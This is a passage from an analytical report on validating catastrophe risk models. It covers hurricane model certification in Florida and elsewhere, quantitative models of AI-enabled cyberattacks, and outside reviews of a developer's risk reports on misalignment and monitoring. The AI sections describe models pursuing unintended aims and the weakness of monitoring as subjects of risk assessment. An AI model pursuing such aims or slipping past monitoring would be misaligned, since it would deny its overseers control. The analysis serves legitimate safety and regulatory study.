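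Modellers may disagree about how rare a hurricane was even after it has happened. At an industry meeting after Katrina, the head of RMS called the hurricane's loss of about $60 billion a tail event, meaning a rare extreme, but said the storm itself was not especially unusual. Clark, then at AIR, put the return period of such a loss at about 30 years but considered the storm extreme because it was so large for its strength. Katrina alone could not show who was right. PropertyCasualty360, which reported the exchange, also quoted Clark as saying that models could differ by a factor of five or more in some areas.

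### Averaging models

Averaging several models is better than picking one at random unless they all agree, because the squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus the variance between them. How much averaging helps depends on the true loss. The table assumes two possible true losses for the 1996 portfolio and measures a typical model's error by the square root of the models' average squared error.

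| True loss | Typical error of one model | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| $45 million | $10.2 million | $3.5 million |
| $80 million | $39.7 million | $38.5 million |

Averaging rival models' estimates removes most of the typical error when the true value lies among them, because their errors partly cancel, but it hardly helps when the true value lies far outside them.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine the models' results. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The ordinary average is 1 in 182. The geometric average, which the Reactor Safety Study used for its control rods, is 1 in 316. The ordinary average is clearly justified if one of the two models is right and each is equally likely to be. It also gives more influence to the higher estimate, which is how one expert could affect Livermore's mean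 so strongly. In *Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* (1991), Cornell looked for a way to use the most stable information from both studies and noted that their medians were much more alike than other parts of their results.

Averaging helps insurers by reducing sudden changes in their estimates. Milliman's *Catastrophe models* points out that a new version of a model can change an insurer's results materially even when the insured properties stay the same. If an insurer averages four models with similar estimates and one vendor raises its figure by 40%, the average rises by about 10%. But if all four vendors raise their figures by 40%, as three nearly did in 2006, the average rises by 40%.

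Averaging would also make cherry-picking harder, provided that the regulator chose the models and their weights. The regulator should still publish the separate estimates, because an average of $41.5 million does not show that one model gave $57 million. That difference may come from a mistake in that model or from something the other three omit.

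## Certification of catastrophe models by insurance regulators

Comparing hurricane models does not show which one is right, but regulators still have to decide which ones insurers may use to justify their prices. Florida has certified models since 1996 and publishes its standards, its schedule and many of its letters, so outsiders can judge how much to rely on a certificate.

### What the Florida statute requires

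Insurers and regulators soon argued about the models that came into use after Hurricane Andrew, because a higher modelled loss supports a higher premium. The 1995 law, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* in the Florida Statutes, gives two reasons for creating the commission: rates must be neither excessive nor inadequate, and the state needed experts "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Originally, some models were referred to the commission after the state's insurance department had rejected them.

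The commission has 12 unpaid members. The state's chief financial officer appoints five of them: an actuary from an insurance company and four university experts, in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and hurricane meteorology. The others include the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of Citizens (the state-backed insurer) and a structural engineer.

An insurer that bases its rates on an approved model may not adjust the model's results. The commission does not set premiums, because the state's insurance regulators have final authority over rates. The statute expressly allows insurers to use a straight average of several models for flood insurance but has no such provision for hurricane insurance. Florida might therefore have to change the law before it could require insurers to blend hurricane models to stop them from picking the most convenient one.

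### From submission to vote

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology adopted its latest rules in October 2025. They contain 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer science. Vendors had until 1 November 2026 to ask for a review. Each vendor must explain how its model meets every standard, answer set questions called disclosures, and fill in forms with the model's results. On one form, vendors must report the model's losses at return periods from 5 to 10,000 years.

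A Professional Team of outside experts then visits the vendor. In November 2025 the team had 11 members, with at least two for each of the five technical disciplines. The team inspects the data and code and watches the vendor run the model, so that the vendor cannot recalibrate it just to produce the desired results. If the model fails a standard, the team reports the failure but may not tell the vendor how to fix it.

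Vendors refused to reveal trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen, so in 2005 the legislature exempted these secrets from the state's open-records and open-meetings laws. The team sees all the secret material, and the commissioners discuss much of it in a closed but recorded meeting. The vendor hands out numbered copies and collects them before anyone leaves.

The commission votes in public, by roll call. A model that fails one standard fails the whole review, though the vendor can appeal. If the model passes, the chair sends a letter of acceptance. Letters under the 2025 standards will expire on 1 November 2029, and insurers may use a model for 120 days after its acceptance expires.

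### Past storms and other tests

The standard on known losses requires the model to estimate past hurricane losses "in an unbiased manner". Vendors must use claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens, and must cover hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (both 2024) where data are available. They compare actual and modelled losses as shares of the insured value. For example, if an insurer covered $10 billion of property in a storm's path and paid $200 million in claims, the actual loss would be 2%, and a modelled loss of $240 million would be 2.4%.

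Five storms are enough to detect a large, consistent error but not a small one, since even an unbiased model would err in the same direction on all five about 6% of the time. The standard sets no numerical limit on error, so the team and the commission have to judge what is acceptable. Vendors may also have used claims from the same storms to build their damage functions, in which case a good match is partly due to fitting.

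The standard on sampling error does have a number. The standard error from running a limited number of simulated years must be below 2.5% of the expected loss in each county. If yearly losses in a county have a standard deviation five times their mean, the vendor needs

(5 / 0.025)² = 40,000

simulated years. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it controls the one error that more computing can remove. Vendors must also analyse which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty of their results, but that standard sets no maximum for the uncertainty itself.

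Another standard forbids vendors from offsetting an error in one part of a model with an opposite error in another. Suppose a model makes the winds in one hurricane too strong, which doubles the estimated damage, and the vendor halves the damage functions to match the claims. The total loss for that hurricane is then correct, but when the model gets the next hurricane's winds right, it will estimate only half the true loss. Comparing total losses for the first hurricane would not reveal this, so the reviewers examine the wind and damage calculations separately.

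Some requirements can be checked without hurricane data. Expected losses must fall as the deductible rises, must not rise when a building is stronger, all else being equal, and must be above zero in every valid Florida ZIP code. These checks can catch serious mistakes in a model of any catastrophe, however rare, but a model with ten times the true hurricane rate would pass them all.

The 2025 edition also has new standards on artificial intelligence (AI). Vendors must document where they used AI to develop or run the catastrophe model, how they trained the AI and how they measured its effectiveness.

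### What approval certifies

The statute calls for models that are "accurate or reliable" but does not define either word. The commission defines a model as accurate if it meets the standards, and as reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. It adds that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" exact agreement with known facts.

These definitions are modest but reasonable. When the commission approves a model, it certifies that competent people built it with defensible methods, documented it, and showed that it reproduces past losses acceptably, but not that its 100-year loss is correct. The seven models approved in 2021 still gave widely different results.

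In the acceptance letter, the state finds a model "sufficiently accurate and reliable", which a homeowner could easily take to mean more than it does. The letter would be clearer if it also included how much the approved models' estimates differ.

### Software updates and the equivalence letters

Approval applies to a particular version of a model on a particular software platform, the program that insurers use to run it. Vendors update their platforms often, and a full review each time would be impractical, so the vendor describes the update and certifies that it has tested the new platform and that the Florida results are unchanged. An officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist sign the certification form. The commission's chair consults at least two members of the Professional Team and decides whether to approve the new platform, without a commission vote.

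Martin (2025), the commission's acting chair and structural engineer, confirmed in a letter to Verisk on 19 June 2025, six days after the firm's request, that its hurricane model on the new platform, Touchstone 2025, was functionally equivalent to the same model on the previous one. From June 2025 to August 2026, Martin sent 13 similar letters, covering 14 platform versions, to Moody's, which now owns RMS. The replies took 4 to 21 days.

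This is a sensible way to handle routine updates, but it is only verification, and much of it relies on the vendor's own statements. The vendor does not have to send comparisons of the results unless the chair asks for them, and insurers may use the new platform for up to 60 days before a letter arrives. The letters say that each update "appears functionally equivalent".

A long series of updates could also let a model drift. In the 2025 letters to Moody's, each new version was compared with an older one, Risk Modeler 2.38.0. Since January 2026, each has been compared with the version just before it. If every update could change a loss by 0.5%, nine updates in the same direction would change it by about 4.6%, though the rules for these updates allow no such change. The letters also keep one fixed comparison, with the model on Moody's RiskLink 25.0 platform, which is a good safeguard as long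 as someone runs it.

The commission has stricter rules for unintended differences between the approved model and the one that insurers are using. A vendor that discovers one must report it. If the difference changes expected losses by no more than 1% in any ZIP code, and barely changes large losses at each return period, the vendor has 14 days to correct the model. If the difference is larger, the commission immediately suspends its approval, and the vendor loses that approval if it doesn't correct the model within 60 days. These rules give vendors a strong reason to test their software before release, but could also discourage them from checking it closely afterwards.

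### Five vacant seats

The chief financial officer fills five of the commission's seats. At least four of them were occupied in the member list of March 2023, and all five were vacant in the list of May 2025. The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) explained that Florida had been without a chief financial officer for several months and that five commissioners had been "deemed ineligible to serve". Under the statute, these members' terms end with the term of the officer who appointed them.

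The state had a new chief financial officer by November 2025, but the seats were still vacant in the member list of 25 August 2026, at least 15 months after a list first showed them empty. The commission therefore adopted its 2025 standards without its statistician, meteorologist, computer scientist, insurance finance expert or industry actuary.

The Professional Team has members in most of these fields, so the technical reviews should suffer less than the vacancies might lead one to expect. But team members advise and do not vote. With seven commissioners present, four votes are enough to approve a model. The next votes are due between May and July 2027, and if the seats are still vacant then, no university meteorologist or statistician will take part. The law is also weak in allowing one official's departure to remove five of the twelve members at once.

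### The short-term forecasts of 2006

In 2006, vendors released five-year models that used a higher hurricane frequency than the long-term average. These models were a difficult case for the commission because Florida's standards based hurricane frequencies on the historical record since 1900. The versions that the commission approved for home insurance rates used long-term frequencies.

The losses that followed were far below the short-term projections. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between Wilma in October 2005 and Hermine in September 2016. If hurricanes hit the state independently at the long-term rate of about six per decade, the chance of none in the ten seasons from 2006 to 2015 is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. If the true rate were 40% higher, the chance would be about 0.02%. The quiet decade was therefore about 11 times as likely under the long-term rate, although it was very unlikely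 under either. Hurricane activity may vary more from decade to decade than this calculation assumes, which would weaken the evidence for the long-term rate.

In hindsight, Florida's caution saved homeowners from paying for an increase in hurricanes that did not come. However, a rule that ties rates to the long-term record would also have excluded a correct forecast of more hurricanes. The better argument for the decision is that the vendors had little evidence that anyone could forecast landfalls five years ahead. The decision protected homeowners only partly, because reinsurers could still use the short-term models to set prices, and insurers pass on part of that cost.

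The 2025 standards are more flexible. A vendor may adjust the historical storms for climate change if it can justify doing so from current scientific literature. The vendor must describe the effect on Florida landfalls and plot the landfall rates with and without the adjustment. This is better than banning such adjustments or accepting them on trust, since reviewers can see how much of a premium depends on the adjustment.

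Insurers outside Florida also have to choose between the two kinds of frequency. The board of the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which covers coastal property, chose long-term frequencies for its 2026 estimate of a 1-in-50-year loss, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Votes on 2026 Operating Budget* (2025). The board combined the results of four commercial models, weighting the highest and lowest at 20% each and the other two at 30% each.

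### A public model, California's reviews and Europe's rules

Florida also has a noncommercial model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which a team led by Florida International University built with state funding. The commission has accepted it under every edition of its standards since 2006. State regulators can use it to check insurers' rate requests, and outsiders can read about its methods in far more detail than a vendor would allow. However, it depends on the same short hurricane record as the commercial models.

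California began reviewing wildfire models in 2025. Insurers had previously based the wildfire part of their rates on an average of at least 20 years of losses, which rose too slowly after the severe fires of 2017 and 2018. The state's insurance department now examines a model before insurers can use it in a rate request, and it completed its first review, of a Verisk model, in July 2025. In return, large insurers that use a model must commit to covering more homes in areas with high fire risk, generally up to 85% of their statewide market share. An insurer with 10% of the state's market would need a share of about 8.5% in those areas.

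This arrangement gives California more direct benefits than certification alone would. But the department that reviews the models also decides on rates and wants insurers to return to the state, so it has a reason to be lenient with a model that justifies higher premiums. In Florida, a separate commission makes the technical decision, and that separation is worth keeping.

The European Union leaves most of the work of validating catastrophe models to insurers. Under its Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. Large insurers may calculate this amount with their own internal model if their supervisor approves it. Many of these internal models include a vendor's catastrophe model, but buying one does not exempt the insurer from any of the requirements. The insurer must understand the model's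 assumptions, test its results against experience and show that it suits the properties the insurer covers.

The advantage is that the insurer has to check the model for its actual use. A model that works well for Florida houses may be poor for German factories, and a general certificate might not show this. The disadvantage is that each insurer has less access to the vendor's code than Florida's Professional Team does, and small insurers may lack the staff to do more than repeat the vendor's explanations. An insurer also cannot test a 200-year loss against its own few decades of experience.

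The two approaches would work well together. A public team could inspect the code and the general method once for everyone, and each insurer could then check whether the model suits its portfolio.

### Terrorism models

No insurance regulator appears to certify terrorism models the way Florida certifies hurricane models. Florida's commission reviews only hurricane and flood models. California's new rules also allow insurers to use terrorism models, but the first models the state reviewed were for wildfire.

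A regulator could apply many of Florida's standards for hurricane models to terrorism models. Reviewers could inspect the code, compare blast calculations with experiments and past bombings, and check that a bigger bomb never causes a smaller loss. They could not compare the model's results with recent insured losses, because there have been too few large attacks in the United States. They would also have little basis for approving an attack frequency, so a certificate would have to state that it did not cover frequency. The same would apply to a certificate for any test of a harm that has never occurred.

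### Objections and replies

Certification is expensive. The hurricane rules alone run to nearly 400 pages, and vendors need specialists in several fields to address them every two years. This could keep small firms out and leave insurers with fewer independent models. The state has reduced the burden somewhat, as its commission no longer revises the standards every year, as it did until 2009. New vendors have also entered, with Karen Clark & Company first winning approval under the 2017 standards and Impact Forecasting under the 2019 standards. The cost therefore does not seem prohibitive, though the number of firms it may have deterred from applying is unknown.

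Secrecy is a more serious problem. Comparing a model with Citizens' claims is one of the most useful tests of it, but vendors may treat the results as a trade secret, even though Citizens is a public insurer. They must publish other comparisons with claims, but they have more freedom to choose which insurers to include. In California, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog has objected that homeowners cannot check secret models that raise their premiums. Vendors reply that nobody would invest in a model that competitors could copy. This is a good reason to protect the code but a much weaker reason to hide how well the model reproduced past losses.

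Some requirements also encourage vendors to concentrate on paperwork. For example, a map of changes must show zero in grey, and a vendor that omits an answer fails an early check even if its model is sound. But good documentation helps reviewers follow a model's calculations, and Florida's standards are designed to prevent untraceable calculations like those in the Reactor Safety Study. The live tests and code inspections also make it harder to pass on paperwork alone. However, a model can meet every standard and still have the wrong rate for the most extreme hurricanes.

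Finally, commissioners may feel pressure over prices, because elected officials appoint some of them, directly or indirectly, and both high premiums and insurer bankruptcies are unpopular. The commission bars vendors from contacting its members directly, except when a member joins an on-site visit. It also transcribes its public meetings and records every vote. These rules make improper influence easier to detect, but they are less effective against a shared preference for models that keep premiums steady, which commissioners could hold in good faith and defend in public.

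## AI risk models that borrow from nuclear engineering and insurance

Regulators can certify a hurricane model because vendors have built one and can compare it with insurance claims. AI companies have mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that leading developers test their systems against these thresholds and assign safeguards to each one, but do not estimate how much harm would follow. In 2025 several groups tried to estimate that harm with methods from nuclear engineering and insurance.

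### Lessons from reactors and other dangerous industries

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. For example, a regulator may require a reactor to survive the break of its largest pipe.

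Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The risk estimates would come from structured expert judgment, updated with test results and incidents. They say the link between laboratory tests and real-world risk still needs to be validated. They also concede that AI developers can't yet offer strong deterministic guarantees, because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to parts that someone designed.

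The same difficulty affects fault trees, which suit a machine whose parts fail at known rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can act on, such as a web browser or a bank account. Assessors ask what harm each item could lead to and trace the path from there to damage in society. They then choose a likelihood band and a severity band for the harm, and a workbook combines their choices into a report card.

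The bands span orders of magnitude because precise figures would be guesswork. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If assessors put these at 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.001 to 0.01, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range accurately reflects the assessors' uncertainty, but a regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell whether the system met it.

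The evidence for each band comes from tests, inspection of the system's internals, experience with comparable systems and the assessors' judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, which would avoid one of the Reactor Safety Study's worst faults. They also propose calibrating the analysis against test results and using it to design further tests. This calibration can correct estimates of what a system can do, but it is much less useful for correcting estimates of how often people will misuse it.

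### From a solved test task to a dollar figure

The most detailed numbers come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful one.

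One model covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the modellers assume 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million. The expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

These inputs come from industry surveys, police and government reports, past cases and the modellers' judgment, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them.

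To add AI, the modellers used test results from BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked 47 of the tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the modellers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

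This is a crude conversion. The agent had solved only two of those 14 tasks, but it had solved three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

The modellers then estimated how an AI system with this ability would help a gang. For most of the estimates, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists. The table compares the most likely values with the estimates for gangs without AI. The "with AI" column also draws on a second test, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions.

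| | Without AI | With AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per gang each year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% |

If AI only helped gangs get into the network, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to about 7.1%, and the expected harm to about $113 million. Each of the seven changes looks modest, but together they would raise the expected harm to about $215 million, more than double the baseline, if the damage per attack stayed the same.

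In their own, more elaborate calculation, the modellers turn each estimate into a probability distribution, draw 100,000 sets of values and calculate the harm for each set. The most common result is around $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The similarity to the original $102 million does not show that AI makes no difference, because the distribution has a long upper tail and its peak lies well below its average. When Murray and colleagues compare averages, the AI of 2025 raises the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

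In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker. That is possible, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Part of the reduction therefore comes from the method, and the same effect may have distorted the results for the other scenarios.

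### How the modellers checked their estimates

The modellers tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities sent for review and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good idea that other modellers could copy, but three planted errors are very few. A reviewer who noticed only 37% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

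They also compared the ransomware model with known payments. By the model's figures, ten gangs, or about 100 people, collect roughly $20 million in ransoms a year. If about 3,000 people work in this trade and all earn about the same, the total is $600 million, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This makes a gross error in ransom income less likely. However, about 80% of the modelled damage is the victims' recovery cost, which the comparison does not cover. The total could also be correct even if the model assumed too many attacks and too low a chance of success. The comparison does not test the estimated effect of AI either.

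For this one scenario, nine human experts also made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the resulting increases in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if it can still solve the easier ones.

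None of these checks compares a forecast with later losses. Murray and colleagues say there are too few data on harm from AI to do that, but they explain how such a test could work. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stayed flat, the modellers would have to re-examine it. Cybercrime is well suited to this test because attacks are frequent. Accurate forecasts of cybercrime would be much weaker evidence for the two models of attacks on electricity networks, where the relevant events are rare.

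### Doubts about the test tasks

A solved task is useful evidence only if it bears on what an attacker has to do, and experts disagree about that. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of experts about a single step, creating and deploying malware. They told the experts that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% with the AI systems then available, and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench.

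The wide range reflects a disagreement about what the puzzles measure. One task had taken the fastest human team about four hours. After discussion, three experts in the first group thought that an AI able to solve it would raise the chance of success to between 55% and 60%. Two in the second group said 33%. The average of the five, 48%, hides this split, as some averages did on the NUREG-1150 panels. In a model that multiplies its inputs, using one group's estimate instead of the other's would change the final result by a factor of about 1.8.

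The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group replied that a puzzle is a well-defined, isolated problem, while real malware has to handle many connected ones.

Experts raised similar doubts in the ransomware study. The modellers linked performance on Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files. Many of the experts found it hard to infer skill in negotiating a ransom from Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues agree that neither test suits this step.

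In the pilot, Murray and colleagues recommend improving the evidence with experiments that measure how much better people perform a realistic task with AI than without it. They write that "building more CTFs" (capture-the-flag puzzles) "won't help". The experiments seem like the right approach, though they are expensive, soon go out of date, and can't cover the most capable state attackers. The modellers defend expert judgment as the only way to estimate the effect of AI systems that do not exist yet.

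### Asking experts for the final answer

Critics have also questioned whether the multiplication is worthwhile. A modeller could instead describe a new AI system in full to security experts and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts could then consider effects that the formula leaves out. For example, criminals will launch more attacks if attacks become more profitable, companies will spend more on defence as losses rise, and the easiest victims may already have been robbed.

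Leaving out such connections can bias the result. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, five gangs each have a 2% chance of success, and in the other, a 10% chance of success attracts fifteen gangs. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 successful gangs. The true average is (5 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.10) / 2 = 0.8, a third higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link. They also hold defences constant, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

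The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and make experts less likely to imagine different scenarios. They cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates. A detailed model also helps defenders see which step of an attack to make harder, which a single figure for total damage cannot do. They accept that errors in combining the answers might cancel the benefit, and they would like to use both methods and compare the results.

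The critics have the stronger argument about accuracy, at least until someone runs that comparison. Experts who agree about every step may still disagree about the total, and the modellers' choice of formula then determines the result without any debate. But a single overall guess would be almost impossible to audit. The sensible course is to ask experts to estimate both the steps and the total, and to investigate any large gap between the calculated total and their overall guess.

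### Harms that nobody has listed

Both methods require someone to identify the harm first. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios partly for their historical prevalence, and accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. They argue that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of ordinary cybercrime losses, but the argument is much less reassuring for catastrophes.

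In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. To move events out of the last group, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Decision-makers would then receive a summary, and the process would repeat.

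Their precedent is a form that the US government's terrorism insurance program sent to insurers in 2024. The program asked each insurer to estimate its losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta under specified wind conditions. This shows that underwriters can put a price on an event that has never happened. But the program asked only what the attack would cost, so the precedent offers little help with the harder question of how likely it is.

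Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, their proposed process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone. They also find that the scenario writers and the underwriters should work independently, presumably because people who have written a vivid story may overrate its chances. The model can show that the process would work if underwriters' estimates were reasonably good, but experiments are needed to test whether those estimates would be good for AI catastrophes.

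A simple test could at least indicate how incomplete the list is. If two independent teams each wrote 20 scenarios and ten appeared on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the teams had found 30. The estimate would be too low if both teams had read the same books and overlooked the same dangers, which is quite likely.

### Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

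Other proposals would require AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm or to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn more interest than they would on a safe investment, but they lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. If a $500 million bond has a 1% chance of being triggered each year, investors expect to lose $5 million a year and will want at least that much in extra interest. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

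Insurance is attractive because a developer with better safeguards might pay less. But somebody still has to estimate the probability. An insurer needs an exceedance probability curve, whereas the cyber models' wide ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly harm. Murray and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest modelling the severity tail separately.

The market price of a catastrophe bond would combine many investors' opinions, but it would not be independent evidence if most of them used the same model. It would also reveal little about losses beyond the bond's limit, since investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. The trigger would also be hard to define. Instruments can record a hurricane's wind speed, but after a cyberattack the two sides might spend years arguing over whether AI caused the loss.

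Compulsory insurance would guarantee buyers, but, as with terrorism cover, years without a large claim would not show that the premiums were right. An insurer or vendor selling a catastrophe model for AI losses would also have a commercial interest in having it accepted. Buyers should ask which losses the firm predicted before they happened, and whether those losses resembled the catastrophe they want to insure against.

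## Which validation practices carry over to tests of dangerous AI capabilities

An AI hazard proxy is a test whose result stands in for a serious harm that nobody has observed. A validation practice from another field carries over to such a test only if the conditions it depends on have a counterpart in AI systems. For example, nuclear engineers can learn from pump failures because the industry runs many similar pumps, and seismologists can learn from balanced rocks because they can measure how old and how unstable the rocks are.

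### Independent review and withheld evidence

The Lewis Committee could correct the Reactor Safety Study because its members could rework the calculations. The committee's findings were credible because its members included both defenders and past critics of the study. Reviews of AI risk now exist, but they only partly meet these two conditions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report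 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That doubt limits how much the report's conclusion should change a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose its methods would lead to a finding of low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. A reader who thought there was an 80% chance that the risk was low before seeing that finding should then raise the figure to only 84%.

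The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR's next reviews, in November, drew on much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

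*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveats that this was more likely too high than too low and that a figure above 2 was still plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two versions are compatible, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a smaller number.

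Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of this. The Lewis Committee found a tenfold error about contaminated groundwater by repeating the study's arithmetic, which nobody can do with a redacted figure. Verbal probabilities cause a similar problem. In its report, Anthropic calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if it exists. Reading these as 1% and 70% gives a 0.3% chance of harm, while reading them as 5% and 55% gives 2.3%.

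Outside review has changed at least one report. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR revised that judgment in light of planned changes to the report and published both versions of its review.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The lack of authority is the most serious objection, because METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite the ties but can see only what the company agrees to show it. A regulator could solve this by choosing the reviewers, including some known critics, and guaranteeing them access. The reviewers would still be judging the quality of an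 argument, and even a good argument can omit a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Success rates for the steps of an attack

Data on components such as pumps and valves helped nuclear engineers because these parts fail often, work separately and stay much the same for years. Neural networks have no such parts, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may also fail in new ways. The steps of an attack are a better counterpart to these components, because evaluators can test an AI system on each step hundreds of times.

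The results are difficult to combine. Take an attack with five steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5^5, or about 3%, of the time. If an attacker who completes the first step always completes the rest, it succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose one AI system raises the success rate of every step to 80%.

| How the steps are related | Each step at 50% | Each step at 80% | Increase |
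|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 33% | 10 times |
| Half the targets weak, half strong | 30% | 44% | 1.5 times |
| Completely dependent | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |

In the middle row, each step succeeds 90% of the time against weak targets and 10% against strong ones, and AI raises these figures to 95% and 65%. This row is probably closer to reality than either extreme, since a company that neglects one defence is likely to neglect others. An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would underestimate the danger without AI by a factor of about ten and greatly overestimate how much AI multiplies it.

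Evaluators can measure this dependence by running the whole attack on a varied set of test networks, whereas nuclear engineers cannot run whole accidents. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in 20 full runs is about 2% if the steps are independent, but 96% with the mixture of weak and strong targets.

Evaluators should also decide how many attempts to allow. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 3%. With up to three independent attempts at each step, it rises to 51%.

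Even accurate success rates would not show how many people will attack or how much damage their attacks will do. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and do not measure risk.

### Scoring the Hugging Face break-in as a precursor

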